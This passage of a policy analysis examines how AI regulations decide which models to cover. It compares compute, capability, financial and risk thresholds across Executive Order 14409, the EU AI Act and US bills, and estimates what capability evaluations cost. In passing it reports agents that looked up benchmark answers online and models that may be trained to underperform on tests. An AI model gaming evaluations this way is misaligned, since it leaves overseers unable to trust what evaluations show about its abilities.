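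The EU's AI Act includes a capability trigger alongside its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission decides case by case, so small developers do not have to work out whether their models meet a changing standard.

### Executive Order 14409

The second attempt came from the federal government, and it has no compute threshold at all. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which sets up the following process:

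1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies creates a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, after consulting other officials.
4. Developers can choose to approach the government and ask whether a model they are developing meets the designation.
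5. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government select together.

The order rules out any mandatory license or approval. The 30 days cover the period before release to trusted partners, not to the public, so ordinary users may wait longer. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days and that Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback.

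This is a nearly pure capability trigger, though a narrow one. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The order also avoids the usual expense of such triggers, which is that developers must run evaluations to find out whether they are covered. The government pays for the benchmark and participation is voluntary, so a startup with an unremarkable model can ignore the process.

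The order reduces the cost of screening but may miss some models it should cover. Developers with something to hide have the least reason to participate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate or if the agencies define the criteria narrowly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do independent assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The assessments would add time and expense.

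The process has also been less voluntary than the order's text suggests. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI had it in mind two weeks later when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Companies therefore faced something like pre-release review, the heaviest duty a trigger can impose, before the agencies had finished the framework or settled what the trigger was.

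### The August framework and the September accord

On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with a group of leading AI companies. The White House has not published it, but people who were briefed told Axios' *Scoop* that it covers only frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk.

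All three conditions have to hold, so capability alone is no longer enough. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its trained parameters, or weights, private. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, falls outside the framework even if its abilities are identical. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One defense of the exclusion is that reviewing an open model's safety controls is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. An article in Tech Policy Press replies that the reasons for government supervision of closed models also apply to open ones. The reply is persuasive about the trigger, because a model is no less capable when users can remove its safeguards,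 though that may justify different duties for open models.

"State of the art" is also a problem because it is a relative standard. A model may stop being state of the art when a rival releases a better one, even though it can still break into computer systems just as well. A compute threshold that rises with the frontier has the same flaw, which a capability trigger is supposed to avoid.

The review of a covered model is demanding. The model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. Axios' sources say many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Smaller developers still complained to Nolan that customers might come to prefer models that had passed the government's review.

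On September 29, six companies signed another agreement with the White House, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding, and it applies to companies by name, so it needs neither a compute trigger nor a capability trigger. On December 3, the signatories and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

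These steps add to the six companies' promises but have not publicly changed which models the government reviews. Two weeks after the accord, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to the public. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would return to numbers that developers can look up, with thresholds for compute, revenue and spending that an official could raise by rule (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

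### Whether developers can predict coverage

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review its model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle but objects to a process whose criteria only officials know. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the NSA director will designate its next model, it can either announce a launch date that may slip by a month or set aside a month for a review that probably won't happen.

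The order lets developers ask the government about models still under development. However, officials at the August meeting reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes sense for the evaluators, because further training can change the result, but it means developers get their answer late.

De Mooy argues that the government could reduce the secrecy by publishing some of its criteria without revealing how it tests. She proposes that it state in unclassified form which categories of capability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides. Export controls provide a precedent, since officials have for decades published thresholds such as encryption key length or computer performance while keeping their assessment methods classified. She also suggests a public screen that developers could use to learn whether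 to expect a review.

The precedent supports part of this argument. Developers would know from published categories whether, for instance, automated attacks on computer networks count, and many models that plainly cannot do such things would be ruled out. But a manufacturer chooses the length of an encryption key and knows the speed of its computer from the design. A developer does not choose its model's hacking ability in the same way, and usually cannot measure it until after training, even if the capability test is fully public. In this respect, the length of an encryption key is more like training compute than a capability.

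How much this matters depends on the developer and on what the law requires. A company whose last model was well above the threshold can safely assume that its next one will be too, and a developer of small, specialized models can often assume that its next one will fall below. Developers near the threshold face the most uncertainty, which they can reduce by paying to test partly trained versions. Finding out late whether a model is over the threshold is tolerable if the developer only has to share the finished model before release, but not if the law requires precautions during training.

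SB 1047 offered one way to apply a capability trigger before training starts, which was to base coverage on what a developer could reasonably expect its model to do. Coverage then depends on a forecast, so a model that turns out more capable than anyone reasonably expected would not be covered unless legislators added a second check after training.

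## The case for using compute first and capability second

A law can use compute as its trigger before training, when there is no model to test, and capability afterwards. Koessler and colleagues based their recommendations on this difference. They argued that thresholds for compute, capability and risk each suit a different decision, so one cannot substitute for another.

### What each threshold should decide

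Koessler and colleagues propose using compute to select models for a closer look. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to accept some scrutiny and take precautions, such as protecting the model against theft. Koessler and colleagues do not want regulators to use compute to decide whether a developer may release a model, because compute is too loosely related to risk for such an important decision.

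Capability evaluations inform that decision instead. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may have to pause until adequate safeguards are in place, but can then go ahead.

Risk estimates are too unreliable to decide individual cases, but they can help set the capability threshold. This involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the ways a model could lead to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government will not accept a model that raises the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Analysts estimate that a model able to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes would raise it by 0.3 points, and that one able only to summarize textbooks would raise it by 0.01 points. The capability threshold then belongs between those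 two levels of ability.

Other industries already use numbers like these. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Nobody can estimate AI risks that well, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform the capability threshold but not to determine it. They noticed that AI companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Even rough risk estimates might correct this habit.

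Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP under a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both notify the regulator and secure their systems before training. Evaluations then show that one model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so its developer has to add safeguards before release. The other model cannot do this, and its developer has no further obligations. The second model didn't need the extra scrutiny, but its developer only had to do one round of testing and some security work, which is a much smaller burden than having the product blocked.

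The scheme does little about dangerous models below the compute threshold. It does not evaluate them, so better evaluations would not help find them.

"Capability second" can also mean two things in law. Koessler and colleagues described a system in which compute alone brings a model under the rules, and the capability evaluation is one of the duties that follow. A legislature could instead write a staged trigger, which covers a model only once it has met both tests. Evaluators might do the same work in either system, but a staged trigger would never cover a harmless model, while the system Koessler and colleagues described would still hold its developer to the basic duties.

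### Both tests, or either one

People use "hybrid" for two designs that make opposite mistakes. Under an AND design, the law covers a model only if it meets both the compute test and the capability test. This usually spares some harmless models that a single test would have caught, but a dangerous model escapes if either test misses it, so recall can be no higher than that of the worse test. Under an OR design, meeting either test is enough. Recall is at least as high as that of the better test, but the law covers a larger number of harmless models.

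The two designs also need very different amounts of testing. Under an AND design, only the few models above the compute threshold need a capability evaluation. Under an OR design, the law covers those models anyway, so the models that need evaluation are the ones below the threshold, which include nearly every model anyone trains. An OR design therefore catches additional dangerous models only if somebody pays to evaluate models below the threshold.

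A Senate bill from December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (US Congress, 2024), used AND. It never became law. A covered model had to meet three conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
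- Users in the United States could access it.

The second condition describes a kind of model and sets no level of performance, though it looks like a capability test. A developer could have applied it without running an evaluation, which made screening easy. But it would have excluded very few models, because a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run usually wants a general-purpose model. The bill would have covered and missed nearly the same models as a plain 10^26 threshold.

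The third condition, read literally, excluded models that nobody in the country could use yet, even though the bill's main purpose was to have officials review models before release.

The capability evaluation came after a model was covered, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed it, with a baseline of what a person could do toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. The developer would have run the evaluation and submitted the results. Officials could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if they found the risks insufficiently mitigated. The government would have paid to design the test and review the results, and the developer would have paid to run it. The Secretary of Commerce would also have had to recommend changes to the definition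 at least every two years, based on models' dangerous capabilities, so Congress could have tied the trigger more closely to capability over time.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 used an OR design, in which meeting either the compute trigger or the capability trigger was enough to cover a model. It left developers to assess the capability of models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. An OR design is easier to accept if a public authority has to make those assessments, as in the EU.

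### Compute as a presumption

A law can also treat compute as presumptive evidence of capability, so that it covers every model above the compute threshold unless the developer shows that its model lacks the capability in question.

Presuming that a model above the compute threshold is covered resembles requiring both triggers, since a model that clearly fails the capability test is exempt. The two rules differ when the evidence is unclear. If the regulator has to prove that a model is capable, an inconclusive evaluation leaves the model outside the law, but under a presumption the model stays covered. Since the absence of a capability is hard to prove, the burden of proof could decide many cases. A presumption also makes a developer that wants an exemption pay for the evidence, which it is well placed to produce because it already has the model.

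The EU AI Act is the main example, and it has two compute thresholds. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought it infeasible to write a precise list of the capabilities such a model must have, and it wanted conditions that many developers could check easily. It allows exceptions for models with unusually narrow or broad abilities. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but a model below the threshold can be if it is unusually versatile. Developers of general-purpose models must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

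The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the legal test for that class is capability. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change that number, though whether it should is disputed. It can also add benchmarks, and experts convened by the Joint Research Centre (2025), its research service, have studied ways to categorize models.

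### Contesting the presumption

A developer that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer reports its estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. This is a small burden for the developer.

With the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer must support this with evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, training techniques and expected use of tools. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. They must give reasons, and before rejecting the arguments they must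 send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

Few developers are likely to find this attractive. Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties, so a developer has to pay for both the argument and compliance until the Commission agrees. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The developer must submit its argument with the notice, which may be due before training begins. At that point it has only forecasts, which a skeptical official could dismiss as unreliable. A developer whose rebuttal succeeds must still notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

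Developers just above the line have the best chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Suppose the leading models used 10^27 FLOP and a small company trained one with 1.5 × 10^25. If the small company's model scored far below the leading models on benchmarks, the company would have a reasonable case, and success would spare both it and the Commission pointless work. This makes the presumption more precise than a fixed compute trigger as the frontier advances. However, because the comparison is with other models, the same argument might succeed for a model that had fallen well behind the frontier but was still dangerous.

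### Designation below the line

The EU also has an OR route, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A widely used model could therefore qualify through its impact even if other models were more capable.

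The heavier duties begin when the Commission tells the developer that it has designated the model. Until then, the Commission and the panel are responsible for finding the model and building a case. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, governs how developers give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

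The Commission can also designate a model that met the compute threshold but whose developer failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from when the model met the legal test, and the developer may have to pay a fine, so it gains nothing by withholding the notification.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model is designated because of its capability or impact must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

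The work is divided as follows:

| Step | What the developer does | What the Commission does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice above 10^25 FLOP | Estimates compute and explains the method | Receives the notice |
| Rebuttal | Gathers evidence and keeps complying | Reviews the evidence, hears the developer and gives reasons |
| Designation below 10^25 FLOP | Provides access if the Commission evaluates the model | Finds the model and makes the case, with help from the panel |
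| Reassessment | Presents new reasons after six months | Decides whether to look again |
| Duties once covered | Evaluates the model, reduces risks, reports incidents and maintains security | Supervises and enforces |

Developers have to carry out a full evaluation only in the last row, as part of the oversight workload. They don't need one to learn whether they are covered, although a developer that contests the presumption may choose to pay for one as evidence. The EU has largely avoided the circularity problem this way, but recall below 10^25 FLOP depends on how hard the Commission and the panel look for models that should be covered.

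The Commission has had little time to investigate so far. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties.

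There appears to be no public record of a developer successfully rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission designating a model on capability grounds. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published at the end of July, mentions neither, though it does note that the panel's 60 experts had only recently held their first meeting. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which should make its decisions easier to follow. Until such cases appear, the EU's scheme works much like a plain compute trigger at 10^25 FLOP, and nobody can say how well rebuttal and capability designation correct it.

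### Filtering by money

American legislators have mostly tried to correct compute thresholds by adding financial ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills often combine a high compute threshold with one for compute cost or revenue.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed combining the EU's number with an American-style filter. As Quartz reports, its framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earned over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk:

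- biological weapons
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- loss of control over AI systems
- AI that speeds up the development of further AI

An independent evaluator would review the findings, and the government could block or delay a release. The rules would use compute and money to select the models, then use evidence about capability to help decide what happens to them.

A financial filter takes almost no extra work to apply, because companies already track their revenue and spending. It also makes a low compute threshold easier to accept, since every covered developer could afford the evaluations. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product would escape a threshold based only on revenue, but the spending test in Anthropic's proposal would cover it if it spent enough on research.

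But a developer's finances are an even weaker sign of a model's danger than compute is. If a startup with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, this filter would exclude it. The filter adds another condition that a model must meet to be covered, and each added condition can only reduce the share of dangerous models the rule covers.

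The dispute over the threshold intensified in October, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, questioned whether 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

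Sacks's prediction is fair as a point about compute alone. If chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler reported, a run of 10^25 operations will cost under $2 million by 2028, which many startups could afford. Sacks would have a strong case if the bill dropped the financial filter from June. If the bill keeps the filter, a startup would be exempt until it had $500 million in AI-related revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The prediction would then be hard to defend, and could come true only slowly, as industry growth carried more companies past those fixed dollar amounts.

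Other critics thought the bill would give the government too little power over covered models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

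The draft bill sets a risk threshold, under which the government would have to show that a specific model was about to cause great harm. Because risk estimates are unreliable, that burden of proof would favor release. In the EU, a model above the compute threshold stays covered even when its risk is uncertain. A bill could cover too many companies, as Sacks feared, and still rarely stop a dangerous model.

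### A public screen in front of classified tests

Executive Order 14409 already provides for a capability evaluation, the NSA's classified benchmark, but it has no public first stage. De Mooy proposes adding one. Officials would keep their detailed tests secret and publish a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, which they would revise as the technology changed.

Publishing the compute threshold but keeping the capability tests secret has an advantage over making both public or both secret. Most developers only need to know that their models are nowhere near a review, and a public threshold can assure them of that. Developers above the threshold would know to leave time for testing, but would find it harder to train a model to underperform on tests whose contents they did not know.

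De Mooy describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk", since better algorithms and cheap post-training can improve a model without pushing it over a compute threshold. Still, compute seems better for the early warning De Mooy wants developers to have, because they can't screen for capability until they have a model to test.

Either version would act as the first half of an AND design. If the NSA tested only the models that the screen flagged, its benchmark could not catch the ones the screen missed, however good the benchmark was. To address this, De Mooy proposes that the government also watch for significant post-training changes, consider whether a model's weights are open and how widely people use it, and collect incident reports. This information could give officials a reason to examine a model that the screen had missed, as the scientific panel's alerts do in the EU. But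 the order makes participation voluntary, so a developer could still decline to hand the model over.

One gap would remain even if every developer took part. De Mooy notes that dangerous capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, sharing memory and tools, while existing rules apply to individual models. A company might connect three models that each fall below the screen and get a system that can break into networks that none of the models could break into alone. De Mooy would extend review to the combined system and hold whoever assembles it accountable. That could include companies that have never trained a model and so have no training compute to count.

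## What a capability check costs

The cost to a developer of checking whether a capability trigger covers its model depends on the kind of test. Running a set of automated agent tests on one model can cost less than $1,000. The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology cost $1.9 million.

### Tests that software can score

The simplest check is an automated benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The Decoder reported that a full run cost $9,940 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token, which accounts for the whole difference. A developer testing its own model would probably spend less, because it would pay for computing time instead of the customer price. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began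 to report how cached input (text that a model has already processed) affects the cost of a run, so totals from before and after then may not be comparable.

Writing the benchmark also costs money. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of $0.4 million for a test of virology troubleshooting and a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark. Spread over 1,000 models, LAB-Bench would cost only $2,900 per model. But models now outperform experts on most such benchmarks within months, and after that a benchmark can no longer show that a model is harmless. If LAB-Bench had been able to show this for only ten models, it would have cost $290,000 per model.

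Agent evaluations are harder to run because the model has to complete a task over many steps, such as repairing software or finding information on the web. It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Setting up a benchmark used to take up to a week of one person's work and running it could take weeks more, but the paper's shared software cut both to hours.

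*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs. Testing one model in one scaffold on the study's benchmarks typically cost about $800. The most capable models could cost far more, up to $2,829 on one benchmark. Adding up the most expensive run on each of seven benchmarks gives about $7,600.

These are mostly prices for a single run, and a model that solves a task once may fail the next time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more careful procedure:

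1. Evaluators try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
2. They run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs.
3. They look for runs in which the model got a good score without doing the task, and for runs in which it ran out of tokens.
4. Several people review the suspicious runs before anyone calculates a result.

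The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break. METR gives no price. Ndzomga found that one attempt at a software repair task could cost as much as $32, so 1,000 runs might cost about $1,800 to $32,000. If three people worked on the evaluation for two weeks at an assumed $100 an hour, their time would add $24,000.

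Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The smaller set still ranked agents in nearly the right order but predicted their scores much less reliably. This shortcut would therefore work better for a law that compares models with one another, as the EU's "most advanced" test does, than for one with a fixed capability threshold. It also drops the tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, and success on one of those could be the first sign of a new danger.

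Cheap agent tests also have errors that are easy to miss. Kapoor and colleagues paid for runs on one scaffold, then had to discard the results because of leaked data. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) later identified three more errors in the same leaderboard, which its maintainers confirmed. It also describes another benchmark, where a scoring correction moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If legal duties depended on such a score, a developer near the threshold would have good reason to contest it, and the regulator would have to pay for a more careful test.

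### Tests that need people

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and adapt their approach to its responses. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considers this indispensable because fixed benchmarks may miss harms that their designers did not foresee. Assuming ten specialists work full-time for two weeks at $150 an hour, an exercise would cost $120,000, excluding the time needed to find them.

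To claim that a model performs as well as an expert, evaluators also need a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. If two people each spent eight hours on each of those 31 tasks, their 496 hours of work would cost about $74,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If each person spent 32 hours per task, the cost would be about $298,000. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy for them.

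A controlled trial tests whether people do better with the model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. They received no technical instruction and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

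The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, so the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

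The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. It was useful to people who assess biological risk. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of that risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

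Researchers can run cheaper trials, but only to answer narrower questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. That result is weak evidence of whether the same people could keep cells alive in a laboratory.

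METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant spent only eight hours making a piece of software run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design shows how much one model improves on another, but it has no group working without AI.

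The table lists published costs and estimates. The estimates use the assumptions given above or, for staff and calendar time, rough guesses.

| Check | What evaluators do | Money | Staff time | Calendar time | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Score answers to fixed tasks with software | $4,970 to $9,940 per index run (published) | One or two days (estimate) | Days (estimate) | How the model compares with others on those tasks |
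| Agent evaluations | Have the model attempt long tasks repeatedly | About $800 for one typical run (published); $4,800 to $46,000 for six (estimate) | Two to six person-weeks (estimate) | At least one to two weeks (published by METR) | Which tasks the model can complete, and how often |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists seek dangerous help | $120,000 (estimate) | 20 person-weeks (estimate) | Two weeks plus recruitment (estimate) | Whether a skilled person can get such help |
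| Human baselines | Pay professionals to attempt the same tasks | $74,000 to $298,000 for 31 long tasks (estimate) | About 500 to 2,000 hours (estimate) | Months (estimate) | How the model compares with people |
| Controlled trial | Compare people with and without the model | $1.9 million (published) | Four people for over a year (published) | Over a year, with eight weeks of sessions (published) | Whether the model helps people do the task |

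Running benchmarks on 1,000 candidate models at $10,000 each would cost $10 million, which the industry could easily afford. Running a separate trial of each model would cost $1.9 billion. Cost is therefore a strong objection only if the law requires proof that a model helps people do harm, rather than just a benchmark score. Whether benchmark scores predict danger well enough is a separate question.

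Trials are also too slow for deciding whether a new model is covered. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running theirs. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, proposes holding trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still a good guide. Adding a model to an existing trial is easy, so two trials a year might cost around $4 million however many models companies released. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after a worrying result, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

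### Why better models cost more to test

Evaluators need harder tasks for more capable models, and these take people longer to attempt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At an assumed $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $4,000, and at a 270-hour task about $40,000. Evaluators would also have to pay for attempts that failed.

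METR's tasks had already become too easy by the spring, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes almost every task, evaluators have few failures to judge its limits by, so small choices in the analysis affect the result more. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

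The human baselines are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 10 hours could then have a true time horizon of about 4 to 23 hours. The rate of progress hardly changed in the reanalysis, so researchers can still follow the trend. But applying a legal threshold of, say, 12 hours would require a more precise estimate of each model's time horizon, which means paying more people to attempt more tasks.

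Some abilities also need human judges. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none useful. Software can check whether a program works, but an expert has to spend time scoring every attempt at a task like this.

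Even running an existing benchmark on a new flagship model may cost more than before. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of reading cached text. Such increases matter more for long agent tasks that evaluators have to repeat many times than for automated benchmarks, which would still be cheap at several times the price.

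### Why a negative result costs more than a positive one

One real success shows that a model can do a task. Evaluators have to check that the success is real, because agents sometimes cheat. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. But this check may only require reading the record of one attempt.

A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators used a poor prompt or scaffold, or that the model was unlucky. Repetition can deal with bad luck. Suppose a model can break into a certain system in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails six times in a row is:

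0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, evaluators who run the task six times will see no successes about three times out of four. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need 59 runs, which would cost about $1,900 at $32 a run. If the model succeeded in only 1% of attempts, they would need 299 runs, at about $9,600. If it usually succeeded, the first run might be enough to show that it can do the task.

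Repeating runs doesn't fix weak elicitation, because 299 runs with a bad scaffold may all fail for the same reason. Evaluators would have to try other prompts and tools, and repeat the runs with each. They can't try everything, so lawmakers have to specify how much effort is enough before a developer can report that its model lacks a capability.

The biology trial had both problems. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the mistake. More practiced users might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

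The trial was also too small, because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.4%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A rough calculation suggests that an 80% chance would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes only that there was probably no large effect, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A regulator worried about a small increase in a catastrophic risk would need a larger trial.

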